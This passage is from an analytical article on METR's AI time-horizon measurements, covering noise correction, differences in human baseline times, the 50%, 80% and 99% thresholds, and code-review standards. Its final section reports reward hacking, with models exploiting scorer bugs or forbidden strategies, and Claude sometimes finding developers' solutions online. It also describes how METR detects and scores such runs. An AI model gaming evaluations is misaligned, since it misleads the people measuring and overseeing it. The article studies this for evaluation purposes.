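4. Follow the same relation backwards to the point where there would be no noise.

Barry assumed that each equal addition of noise multiplies the horizon by the same factor:

$$\frac{\text{horizon with added noise}}{\text{measured horizon}} = e^{b\lambda}$$

Here *λ* is the variance (the square of the usual spread) of the added noise, as a multiple of the noise variance already present, and *b* is the number Barry estimated. At *λ* = 1, the data contain twice the original noise variance. At *λ* = −1 they would contain none, so the corrected horizon is the measured one divided by $e^b$.

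For Opus 4.6, the factor was about 1.57. Dividing the measured 12 hours by 1.57 gives a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, which is 36% lower. On METR's private tasks alone, the correction lowers the horizon by 26%, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

The weak point of SIMEX is its last step, which assumes that a relation observed while adding noise still holds when removing it. In the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Barry could not rule out any true reduction from zero to 60%.

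The correction brought the results of different statistical methods closer together, which is somewhat reassuring. Noise has much less effect when all AI models share one slope, and the correction then lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This is almost the same as with METR's standard method.

Barry also tried a cruder check that counted every human time above eight hours as exactly eight hours. Several of these tasks probably do take longer, so the cap understates their length, and it doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task that METR estimated at six hours. With the cap, the horizons of recent AI models fell by 10 to 15%, and some were still above eight hours. A few wildly overestimated tasks are therefore not the main reason for the long horizons.

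Unlike most random error, this effect changes the trend. SIMEX hardly changed the horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5, so the correction lowers only the most recent part of the trend line. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, it would lengthen the doubling time from about 138 days to 151 (9%). The effect is larger over a single year. If horizons appear to double three times in a year but the final horizon should be 36% lower, the true number of doublings is 2.4, and the doubling time is about five months instead of four.

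### Easy bugs that looked too easy

Results on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports, show how much a bias can change the trend when it mainly affects short tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared six AI models' horizons on this benchmark, calculated from annotators' time estimates, with the same models' horizons on METR's own tasks.

| AI model | Release | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | Ratio |
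|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | 29.0 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 0.8 |

A line through these six points gives a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 155 days on METR's tasks. (Kwa and colleagues report 143 days for METR's tasks, based on a slightly different set of AI models.) Both columns cover the same AI models, so the whole difference must come from the change in the ratio between the columns, which falls from more than seven to less than one in 13 months.

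METR's contractors took about 8.4 times as long as assumed on the easiest bugs, but only 1.1 times as long on bugs in the one-to-four-hour group. These factors are close to the ratios for the weakest and strongest AI models in the table, so correcting the human times would remove much of the difference between the two doubling times.

This match is suggestive, but the four easy bugs that METR timed took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Because there are only four times and they vary so much, a 95% interval for the average runs from about six minutes to three hours. Even the low end is above the 3.9 minutes that Kwa and colleagues assumed, so their figure is fairly clearly too low, but it is unclear by how much. It was a crude estimate anyway, calculated as the geometric mean of one minute and 15 minutes.

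### Contractors and maintainers

The annotators may have been right about the easy bugs, because they were estimating how long an engineer who already knew the code would take, and METR's contractors did not know it.

Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on real problems from an internal METR code repository. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed to fix the problems, and asked contractors to fix them too. Maintainers judged the results as they would a colleague's work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Witkin treats this as nearly proof that METR's human times are inflated, and that the reported abilities of AI models are therefore inflated too.

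The horizons would be much shorter if they were measured in maintainers' time. One job, writing simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The 2024 AI models that METR tested failed it in all 30 runs. Across these jobs, the models did roughly as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon is therefore better understood as an hour's work for a skilled newcomer than for someone who knows the project.

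The same figures suggest a different conclusion about the trend than Witkin's. Four jobs have times for both groups. Maintainers needed five minutes for three of them and 20 minutes for the fourth. Contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes for the three short jobs and 113 minutes for the longer one. Contractors took about 6 to 19 times as long as maintainers, but the extra time was always between 64 and 93 minutes. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a fixed percentage increase.

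A fixed amount of extra time lengthens short jobs by a far larger percentage than long ones. If contractors need 80 minutes more than maintainers on every job, a job that takes a contractor 100 minutes takes a maintainer 20, and one that takes a contractor eight hours takes a maintainer six hours and 40 minutes. If an AI model's time horizon rises from the length of the first job to the length of the second, it doubles 2.3 times in contractors' time but 4.3 times in maintainers' time. The doubling time is therefore about half as long when measured in maintainers' time.

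That is roughly the difference between METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Both doubling times could be right, because they may measure the same progress against different people's completion times. The evidence is slight, since it covers only four jobs and the contractor's 113-minute attempt needed further changes before METR could use it. The delay caused by missing knowledge may also keep growing on long projects. METR designs its test tasks to need little background knowledge, so the effect on its trend should be smaller.

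### Errors that would change METR's trend

But it probably isn't zero. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which is also fixed overhead.

The table shows how errors of this kind could affect time horizons. It starts with measured horizons that rise from 10 minutes to 320 minutes in 655 days, or one doubling every 131 days, the rate METR found on TH1.1 for AI models from 2023 on. The error sizes are invented, and the table assumes that an error in the human times for tasks of a given length shifts a horizon of that length by the same amount.

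| Error in the human times | True first horizon (minutes) | True last horizon (minutes) | True doublings | True doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 320 | 5.0 | 131 days |
| Every task includes five minutes of reading instructions | 5 | 315 | 6.0 | 110 days |
| Only people twice as fast as the average baseliner finish the long tasks | 10 | 640 | 6.0 | 109 days |
| Specialists would need a third of the time on long tasks | 10 | 107 | 3.4 | 192 days |

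Witkin's argument about specialists concerns the trend. An expert in the right field might do a long task far faster than METR's baseliners did, but couldn't save much time on a very short one. If so, the measured growth is too fast. The maintainers' times don't support this, since familiarity with the code saved the largest share of time on the shortest jobs. But knowing a codebase is different from being an expert in a field, and METR has published no comparison of specialists and non-specialists on its long tasks.

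Correcting the human times for reading time would give a faster estimate of progress than METR reports. Correcting overestimated times for the longest tasks would give a slower one, although the evidence for this error is weaker. The two errors could partly cancel, but nobody has measured them well enough to give a net figure.

ErnestScribbler could not test one case, that of the faster baseliners. METR tries to give people tasks that suit them, which may send the strongest people to the hardest tasks. Assigning tasks at random would not fully solve this, because METR counts only successful attempts, and stronger people are more likely to succeed at hard tasks.

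ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. If they show who made each attempt, a researcher could separate the speed of a person from the length of a task, much as IRT separates ability from difficulty:

$$\log(\text{time taken}) = \text{length of task} - \text{speed of person} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose one baseliner finishes a task in 30 minutes and another needs an hour. Only the faster one completes a harder task, in four hours. METR would set the harder task's human time at four hours. Judging by the shared task, the slower person would probably have needed about eight, and someone midway between them on a log scale would have taken 5.7. The HCAST baseliners attempted about four tasks each on average, so there is some overlap for comparing their speeds in this way.

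## Does it matter whether the bar is 50% or 80%?

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes an AI model's horizon about five times shorter but barely changes the published doubling time. Kwa and colleagues give doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) cites 212 and 213 days from the first version of their study. Both differences are much smaller than the uncertainty of roughly 40 days either way.

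More recent doubling times at 50% and 80% agree less closely. When METR introduced TH1.1, it gave doubling times only at 50%, including 89 days for AI models from 2024 on. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time at 80% for AI models from late 2024 on, and got 4.2 months, or about 128 days. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't prove that the trends have separated, but the gap is a reason to ask why the trends agreed earlier.

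### From one horizon to the other

An 80% chance is odds of four to one, so its log-odds are ln 4, or 1.39. On a success curve with slope *β*, the log-odds rise by *β* each time the task gets half as long. Going from 50% to 80% therefore takes 1.39/*β* halvings:

$$\log_2 h_{80} = \log_2 h_{50} - \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

With a slope of 0.6, task length must halve 2.3 times for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, so the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.7 and 0.54.

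If every AI model has the same slope, the last term of the formula is constant. Raising the bar then lowers every model's time horizon by the same factor, so the two doubling times agree exactly. They also agree if slopes differ between models but 1/*β* has no trend over time, although the points at 80% will scatter more.

The table shows what happens if the slope starts at 0.6 and then follows a trend. It covers the 986 days between the releases of the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, during which the 50% horizon on TH1.1 doubled 6.5 times.

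| Slope at the end | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon, at the end | Doublings at 80% | Doubling time at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 | 5.4 | 184 days |
| 0.6 | 5 | 6.5 | 151 days |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 139 days |

If the slope *β* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the 80% horizon gains about 0.6 extra doublings, which shortens its doubling time by 8%. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 removes twice as many doublings, because the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on 1/*β*.

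### One curve fitted to every task

METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of an AI model's results and takes the 50% and 80% horizons from the points where the curve crosses those success rates. In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limits, Kwa warns that the two horizons are therefore not fully independent. An AI model that gets better at tasks it rarely completes can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

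Suppose an AI model attempts equal numbers of tasks of three lengths, and a later version does better only on the longest.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 97 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |

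The later version is at least as good at everything and still completes 80% of the 15-minute tasks. But fitting the four-hour results flattens the curve, which lowers it for short tasks.

The two thresholds seem to have given different pictures of progress in late 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, recorded METR's figures for GPT-5 in August as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. In December, METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had hardly changed. METR attributed this to Opus 4.5 doing particularly well on longer tasks, which flattened its success curve.

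Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but says METR has too few tasks to fit one with more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that people could easily understand. It added the 80% horizon mostly as a check.

### Failures on very easy tasks

Success curves have become flatter in the newest models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted success curves to the same public data with a somewhat different procedure. The slopes for seven leading AI models of 2025 in TH1.1 are between 0.55 and 0.70 log-odds per doubling of task length, compared with 0.42 to 0.48 for the three newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6). If the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.45 in a year in which the 50% horizon doubles three times, the 80% horizon doubles only 2.2 times.

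Taken at face value, this means that the newest AI models' ability to do harder tasks is improving faster than their reliability. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry suggests instead that a few failures on very easy tasks distort the whole curve.

A logistic curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, so a steep one predicts that a strong AI model will almost never fail a one-minute task. In practice, AI models occasionally do. Logistic regression scores a curve by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each result, so the penalty for a failure is 2.3 points if the curve predicted a 90% chance of success, but 6.9 points if it predicted 99.9%. A handful of surprising failures adds so much to the penalty that a flatter curve scores better, even if it describes the longer tasks less well. The flatter curve crosses 80% at too short a task length and, for a strong AI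 model, crosses 50% at too long a task length.

To show the size of the effect, Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. This reduced the ratio between the two horizons from about ten to roughly four, similar to the ratio for earlier AI models. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon dropped substantially, which Barry thinks is because it is closest to the upper end of the task suite.

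The penalty on steep slopes that METR corrected in March 2026 had flattened the curves further. METR's program maximised

$$C \cdot \text{log-likelihood} - \beta^2$$

with *C* set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results, and the second term is the penalty. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and often use it to prevent extreme estimates, but there was no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero. METR has since raised *C* to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

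The penalty distorted the 50% horizons and generally lowered the 80% horizons of all AI models. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues tried several strengths of penalty and found that the trend hardly changed. This was reasonable reassurance for the AI models of early 2025, but not for later models whose horizons approached the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

Barry then fitted about ten other kinds of curve. Some had thicker tails, which made failures on easy tasks less unlikely. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others minimised squared errors, which limits the effect of any one failure, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the horizons estimated by the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and about 2 at 80%. Most methods lowered the 50% horizon,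 by up to 35%, and some doubled the 80% horizon. Estimates for other AI models generally changed less.

The choice of curve therefore matters more at 80% than at 50%, though METR's intervals are wide enough to contain most of the alternative estimates. Leaving out the public tasks also generally changes 80% horizons more than it changes 50% horizons, and it lowers the 80% horizons of most of the recent AI models.

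In Barry's test on unseen task families, a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted best. Barry had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions improved as the pull got stronger. Barry's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours, and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes instead of 1 hour 10 minutes.

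A shared slope makes the doubling times at 50% and 80% identical by construction, so their agreement doesn't show that the 80% horizon is really growing as fast as the 50% horizon. METR's data are too noisy for differences between individual slopes to improve predictions, and so too noisy to support a separate doubling time at 80%. The apparent standstill in late 2025 is not good evidence of a real one.

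### An average task or a random task

In a February 2026 reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long.

Moss fitted a Bayesian IRT model, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity it estimates. As in Nguyen and Fithian's IRT model, tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, so an "80% horizon" can have two meanings. Moss's *typical* horizon is the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

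Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1.2 on average tasks. Suppose also that half of the tasks of each length are as hard as average tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks a quarter as long.

| Human time | Average task | Hard half | Easy half | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 8% | 92% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 23% | 97% | 60% |
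| 15 minutes | 92% | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 7.5 minutes | 97% | 77% | 100% | 88% |

At one hour, the hard and easy tasks offset each other, so the typical and marginal definitions give the same horizon. On shorter tasks the definitions differ, because the AI model already completes nearly all the easy ones and has little room to improve on them. The 80% horizon is about 27 minutes under the typical definition and about 12 minutes under the marginal one.

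In METR's data, Moss found a much wider gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard and so reports something close to the typical horizon, but that predicting success on a new task requires the marginal one. For the latest AI models, the marginal horizon was about six minutes, which even Moss thought sounded "sort of short".

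The factor-of-26 gap between the definitions changes the level of the trend but not its doubling time. It equals 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. If growth stays exponential, the choice of definition therefore moves Moss's forecast for one-month tasks at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030.

Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. When METR fits a success curve, the results for one-hour tasks include every attempt at every one-hour task, hard or easy. METR doesn't work out which tasks are of average difficulty, so it can't calculate a typical horizon. Barry agreed and added that the spread in difficulty is reflected in the shape of METR's curve. In the table, success on random tasks falls from 80% to 50% as task length rises from 12 minutes to one hour. That is a slope of 0.59, half the slope for average tasks. METR's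 usual slope of 0.6 may already be flattened by the spread in difficulty.

Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure a typical horizon, but did not accept that it was a marginal one. Calculating a marginal horizon requires averaging over the estimated spread in difficulty, which METR's method does not do. Barry replied that the two of them probably agreed, and had meant only that the figure was "closer to marginal".

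The estimates still differ widely. For the newest AI model on Moss's original chart, apparently Opus 4.5, Kwa read off a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about five minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's.

Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times METR had only estimated. If METR lists a 20-minute task at two hours, the task looks easy for its length. Moss's statistical model treats all such discrepancies as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry separated the tasks with estimated times from those with human baselines, and defined the horizon only for tasks with baselines. Moss agreed that the estimated times could explain the gap, and wrote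 that results at 80% are largely "prior-driven", meaning they depend heavily on what the analyst assumes before seeing the data.

One of Barry's later fits is a good check on the size of the claim. It averages an AI model's results over all tasks of similar length, hard and easy, without assuming a curve or spread. For Opus 4.6, that average falls to 80% at a little over an hour, before any correction for noise. If the marginal horizon of the best AI models were about six minutes, the average would have fallen below 80% at much shorter task lengths. METR's 80% horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the evidence that they are wrong by a factor of ten is poor.

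An 80% horizon is also a poor guide to whether an AI model will succeed four times out of five on the *same* task, because repeated attempts at a task tend to end the same way. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tasks of equal length were equally hard and attempts were independent, each attempt would need an 84% chance of success, and at a slope of 0.6 that length would be about seven times shorter than the 50% horizon.

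### Does an AI model fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a reason why horizons shrink as the bar rises. Suppose an AI model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. In survival analysis, this chance is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

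The 50% horizon *h* is then the AI model's half-life. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of many steps that all have to go right.

Ord's curve has one parameter where METR's has two, so it fixes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. If hazard rates halve every seven months, the horizon at any success rate doubles every seven months. This would explain why the doubling times agree.

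Ord overlaid the curve on METR's charts and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own, but called for a formal test. Human baseliners seemed to be an exception. Under the curve, their 50% horizon of about an hour and a half implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of them.

Later analysts tried a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change:

$$p = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

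Here *s* sets the curve's scale and *κ* sets its shape. If *κ* is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an AI model that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Zhao reports that Fergus Hamilton found a *κ* of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models. The 50% horizon is 6.6 times as long as the 80% horizon when *κ* is 0.6, and 3.5 times as long when it is 0.9. These ratios are closer to METR's than Ord's factor of three is. In February 2026, Ord accepted that hazard rates probably decline during a task.

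In Barry's test, the Weibull curve predicted unseen results about as well as METR's logistic curve, so it is a reasonable description of the data. But that doesn't show that AI models become less likely to fail as they work. Ord raised this problem in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao works it out in detail.

An AI model's overall hazard rate can seem to fall as tasks get longer even if the rate is constant on every task. If half of the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half have a half-life of four hours, the model's overall success rate drops to 50% at about 45 minutes. With a single half-life, it would drop to 25% at 90 minutes. Here it is still 39% at 90 minutes and reaches 25% only at four hours, because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half.

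Zhao proves that if *κ* is below 1, the same success curve can arise whether the hazard rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because the curve compares different tasks and does not track any single task from start to finish.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information. If the hazard rate is constant and the same for both tasks, an AI model should be as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rate rises during a task, two successes at the one-hour task are more likely than one at the two-hour task, so the task length with the matching success rate is less than two hours.

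If an AI model's hazard rate were constant, two successes in a row on tasks of a given length would be as likely as one success on a task twice as long. In METR's data, the equivalent task is less than twice as long. For Opus 4.5 on TH1.1, it is about 1.3 times as long. The 95% intervals for nine of ten leading AI models on TH1.1 exclude a factor of two, which points to rising hazard rates. However, none of the ten intervals excludes it when Zhao uses only tasks with baselines.

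The calculation also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, using the open model Qwen3-8B. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt were the largest cause.

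These chains are very different from software projects, so the experiment can't settle whether the assumption fails on METR's tasks. If it does fail there, an AI model may do worse on long tasks because they are harder from the first minute, with no change in its hazard rate as it works. Zhao recommends that test designers record at fixed checkpoints whether an attempt is still on track. METR's records show only whether each attempt passed or failed.

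### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

Kwa points out that some jobs are only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, such as those where mistakes are costly and hard to detect. Employers with such jobs would want to know a model's 99% horizon. The table shows what three success curves imply for a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The last curve uses the slope from Zhao's fit for Opus 4.6.

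| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 47 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 12 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The curves differ by a factor of three at 80% success and almost 30 at 99%. The uncertainty is just as large for newer AI models. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. That would correspond to an 80% horizon of eight hours with a slope of 0.6, or four hours with a slope of 0.42. The 99% horizon could be anywhere from about a minute to half an hour.

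Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If an AI model passes all of 300 unrelated tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true failure rate is 1%. TH1.1 has about 15 tasks for each doubling of human time, and a perfect score on 15 tasks is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%. Kwa and colleagues did not think they could measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

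Measuring a 99% horizon would also require nearly flawless tasks. If 2% of them are broken or unfairly scored, no AI model can score more than 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon will be zero, however good the model is. The relevant tasks would also be very short, and METR notes that such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

The trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, partly because of the two-parameter curve used to estimate them. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because of this similarity, but a change in the curve's slope has 3.3 times as much effect at 99% as at 80%. For example, if the slope had fallen from 0.6 to 0.42 over the 986 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the doubling time would have been 151 days at 50%, 179 days at 80% and about 305 days at 99%.

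## What counts as success on a single task?

The 50% or 80% threshold sets how often an AI model has to succeed across many tasks, but METR first has to decide whether each run succeeded. A stricter standard for single runs usually shortens horizons. It also changes the doubling time unless it shortens the horizons of old and new AI models by the same factor.

### Turning a score into a pass

On the very short SWAA tasks, an answer is either right or wrong. Many longer tasks have a continuous score, such as a program's speed or the share of 175 programming problems solved. Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark for each of these tasks.

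On HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that METR gave its baseliners, and the human time is how long successful baseliners took to reach it. On RE-Bench, the time is instead fixed at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, so the pass marks may be higher than unaided people would reach.

Suppose an AI model does ten runs on eight-hour tasks and scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. The table shows its horizon at three possible pass marks, assuming a slope of 0.6.

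| Pass mark | Runs that pass | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7 of 10 | 21 hours |
| 0.65 | 5 of 10 | 8 hours |
| 0.85 | 3 of 10 | 3 hours |

The runs are identical in all three rows, but the horizon differs by a factor of seven. On HCAST, the effect would be smaller, because people also need longer to reach a higher mark. If raising the mark from 0.65 to 0.85 doubled the human time to 16 hours, the horizon would fall from 8 hours to 6 instead of 3. On RE-Bench, the human time is always eight hours, so it doesn't offset any of the drop.

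Moving the pass marks would change the newest AI models' horizons much more than the oldest ones', because it can't affect the SWAA tasks.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the pass marks by using the continuous scores instead. OpenAI's o3 was still clearly above the long-run trend, so the pass marks don't explain the apparent acceleration up to April 2025. But few AI models could do eight-hour tasks then, so the check could turn out differently today.

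### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Automatic tests check whether a program works, but not whether anyone would want to maintain it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming jobs from two large open-source projects. Each job had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude's code passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of runs. Its time horizon of about an hour would predict a 44% success rate, so by this standard the jobs were about as hard as METR's own tasks.

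METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that the projects could accept none of them as they were. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, however, and zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53% among submissions that pass. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

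METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the code that had passed, a third of the time the original developers took. Counting such a run as a plain failure therefore ignores a lot of useful work. METR also notes that both projects have much higher standards for documentation and testing than many others.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five AI models had written for 95 issues. They decided whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project) without being told whether a person or an AI model had written it. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any code that failed the automatic tests. A small check supported this assumption, with maintainers accepting such code for only one of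 27 issues.

Because human judgement is noisy, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them, so METR divided each AI model's merge rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

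The AI models had one attempt each and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

The stricter standard cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on SWE-bench Verified from about 50 minutes to about 8. Two features of the calculation probably exaggerate the drop. METR used the same human times for both standards, although mergeable code may take people longer to write than code that only passes tests. METR also appears to have fitted the curves to the unadjusted merge decisions, in which even the original developers' work fails 32% of the time.

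Kwa and colleagues also had maintainers grade AI models' work, using six jobs from METR's own repository, and the models did not clearly score lower when people judged them. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ready to merge), close to the 33% success rate predicted from its horizon for jobs that take contractors about 90 minutes. But six jobs are too few to outweigh the larger study.

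Naam found a much larger gap between benchmarks and work inside AI companies, but the tasks differ as well as the standard, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the standard.

### Does the gap grow with newer models?

METR fitted horizons under both standards for all five AI models in the maintainer study. If the stricter standard lowered the horizons without changing their growth rate, the ratio in the last column would be constant.

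| AI model | Release | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by merge decisions (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | June 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 | 2 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 | 8 | 6 |

A line through these rounded figures gives a doubling time of about 4 months by the tests and 14 months by the maintainers' merge decisions. The second figure drops to 8 months without GPT-5, whose code quality METR found much weaker than that of the Claude models. METR warns against drawing conclusions from the difference between the two doubling times. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 2 months shorter under maintainer review to 158 months longer. Most SWE-bench tasks are also of similar length, so the curves often reach 50%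 only beyond the range of the data.

The success rates themselves are less noisy. Test pass rates rose faster than adjusted merge rates, and the gap between them grew by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). This is weak evidence of a widening gap, and it is weaker still when METR includes only models that set a record on release, which reduces the figure to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The trend also differed between projects, with the gap widening by more than 20 points a year on two of the three and narrowing by 12 on the other.

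A gap can also widen in percentage points when the horizon has only shifted in level, with every AI model's horizon divided by the same factor. From the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues on which the code passed the tests rose from about 32% to 66%. If a stricter standard divided every horizon by four, each model's log-odds of success would fall by 1.2 at a slope of 0.6.

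| | Success by tests | Success by the stricter standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| Newer AI model | 66% | 37% | 29 points |

The gap grows by 9 points in 15 months, or about 7 points a year, even though both horizons shrink by the same factor and the doubling time does not change. METR's figure of 9.6 points a year differs from this by much less than the margin of error. The success rates therefore give little reason to think that growth is slower under maintainer review, but they don't rule it out.

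The gap could plausibly widen or narrow. Developers train AI models partly on tasks that a program can check, which should improve test results faster than anything the tests miss. But METR suggests that developers might also use AI models as judges to train for qualities such as readability. Some of those qualities are already improving. In the maintainer study, most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

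The study ends with a model from September 2025, and METR notes that newer ones might give different results.

### Runs that exploit the scorer

An AI model can also get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. In June 2025 METR reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks.

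METR's standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. To find such runs, METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review the suspicious runs and decide the scores. METR made an exception in its 2025 study of open-source jobs, where Claude sometimes found the original developer's solution online. The researchers excluded those runs instead of counting them as failures.

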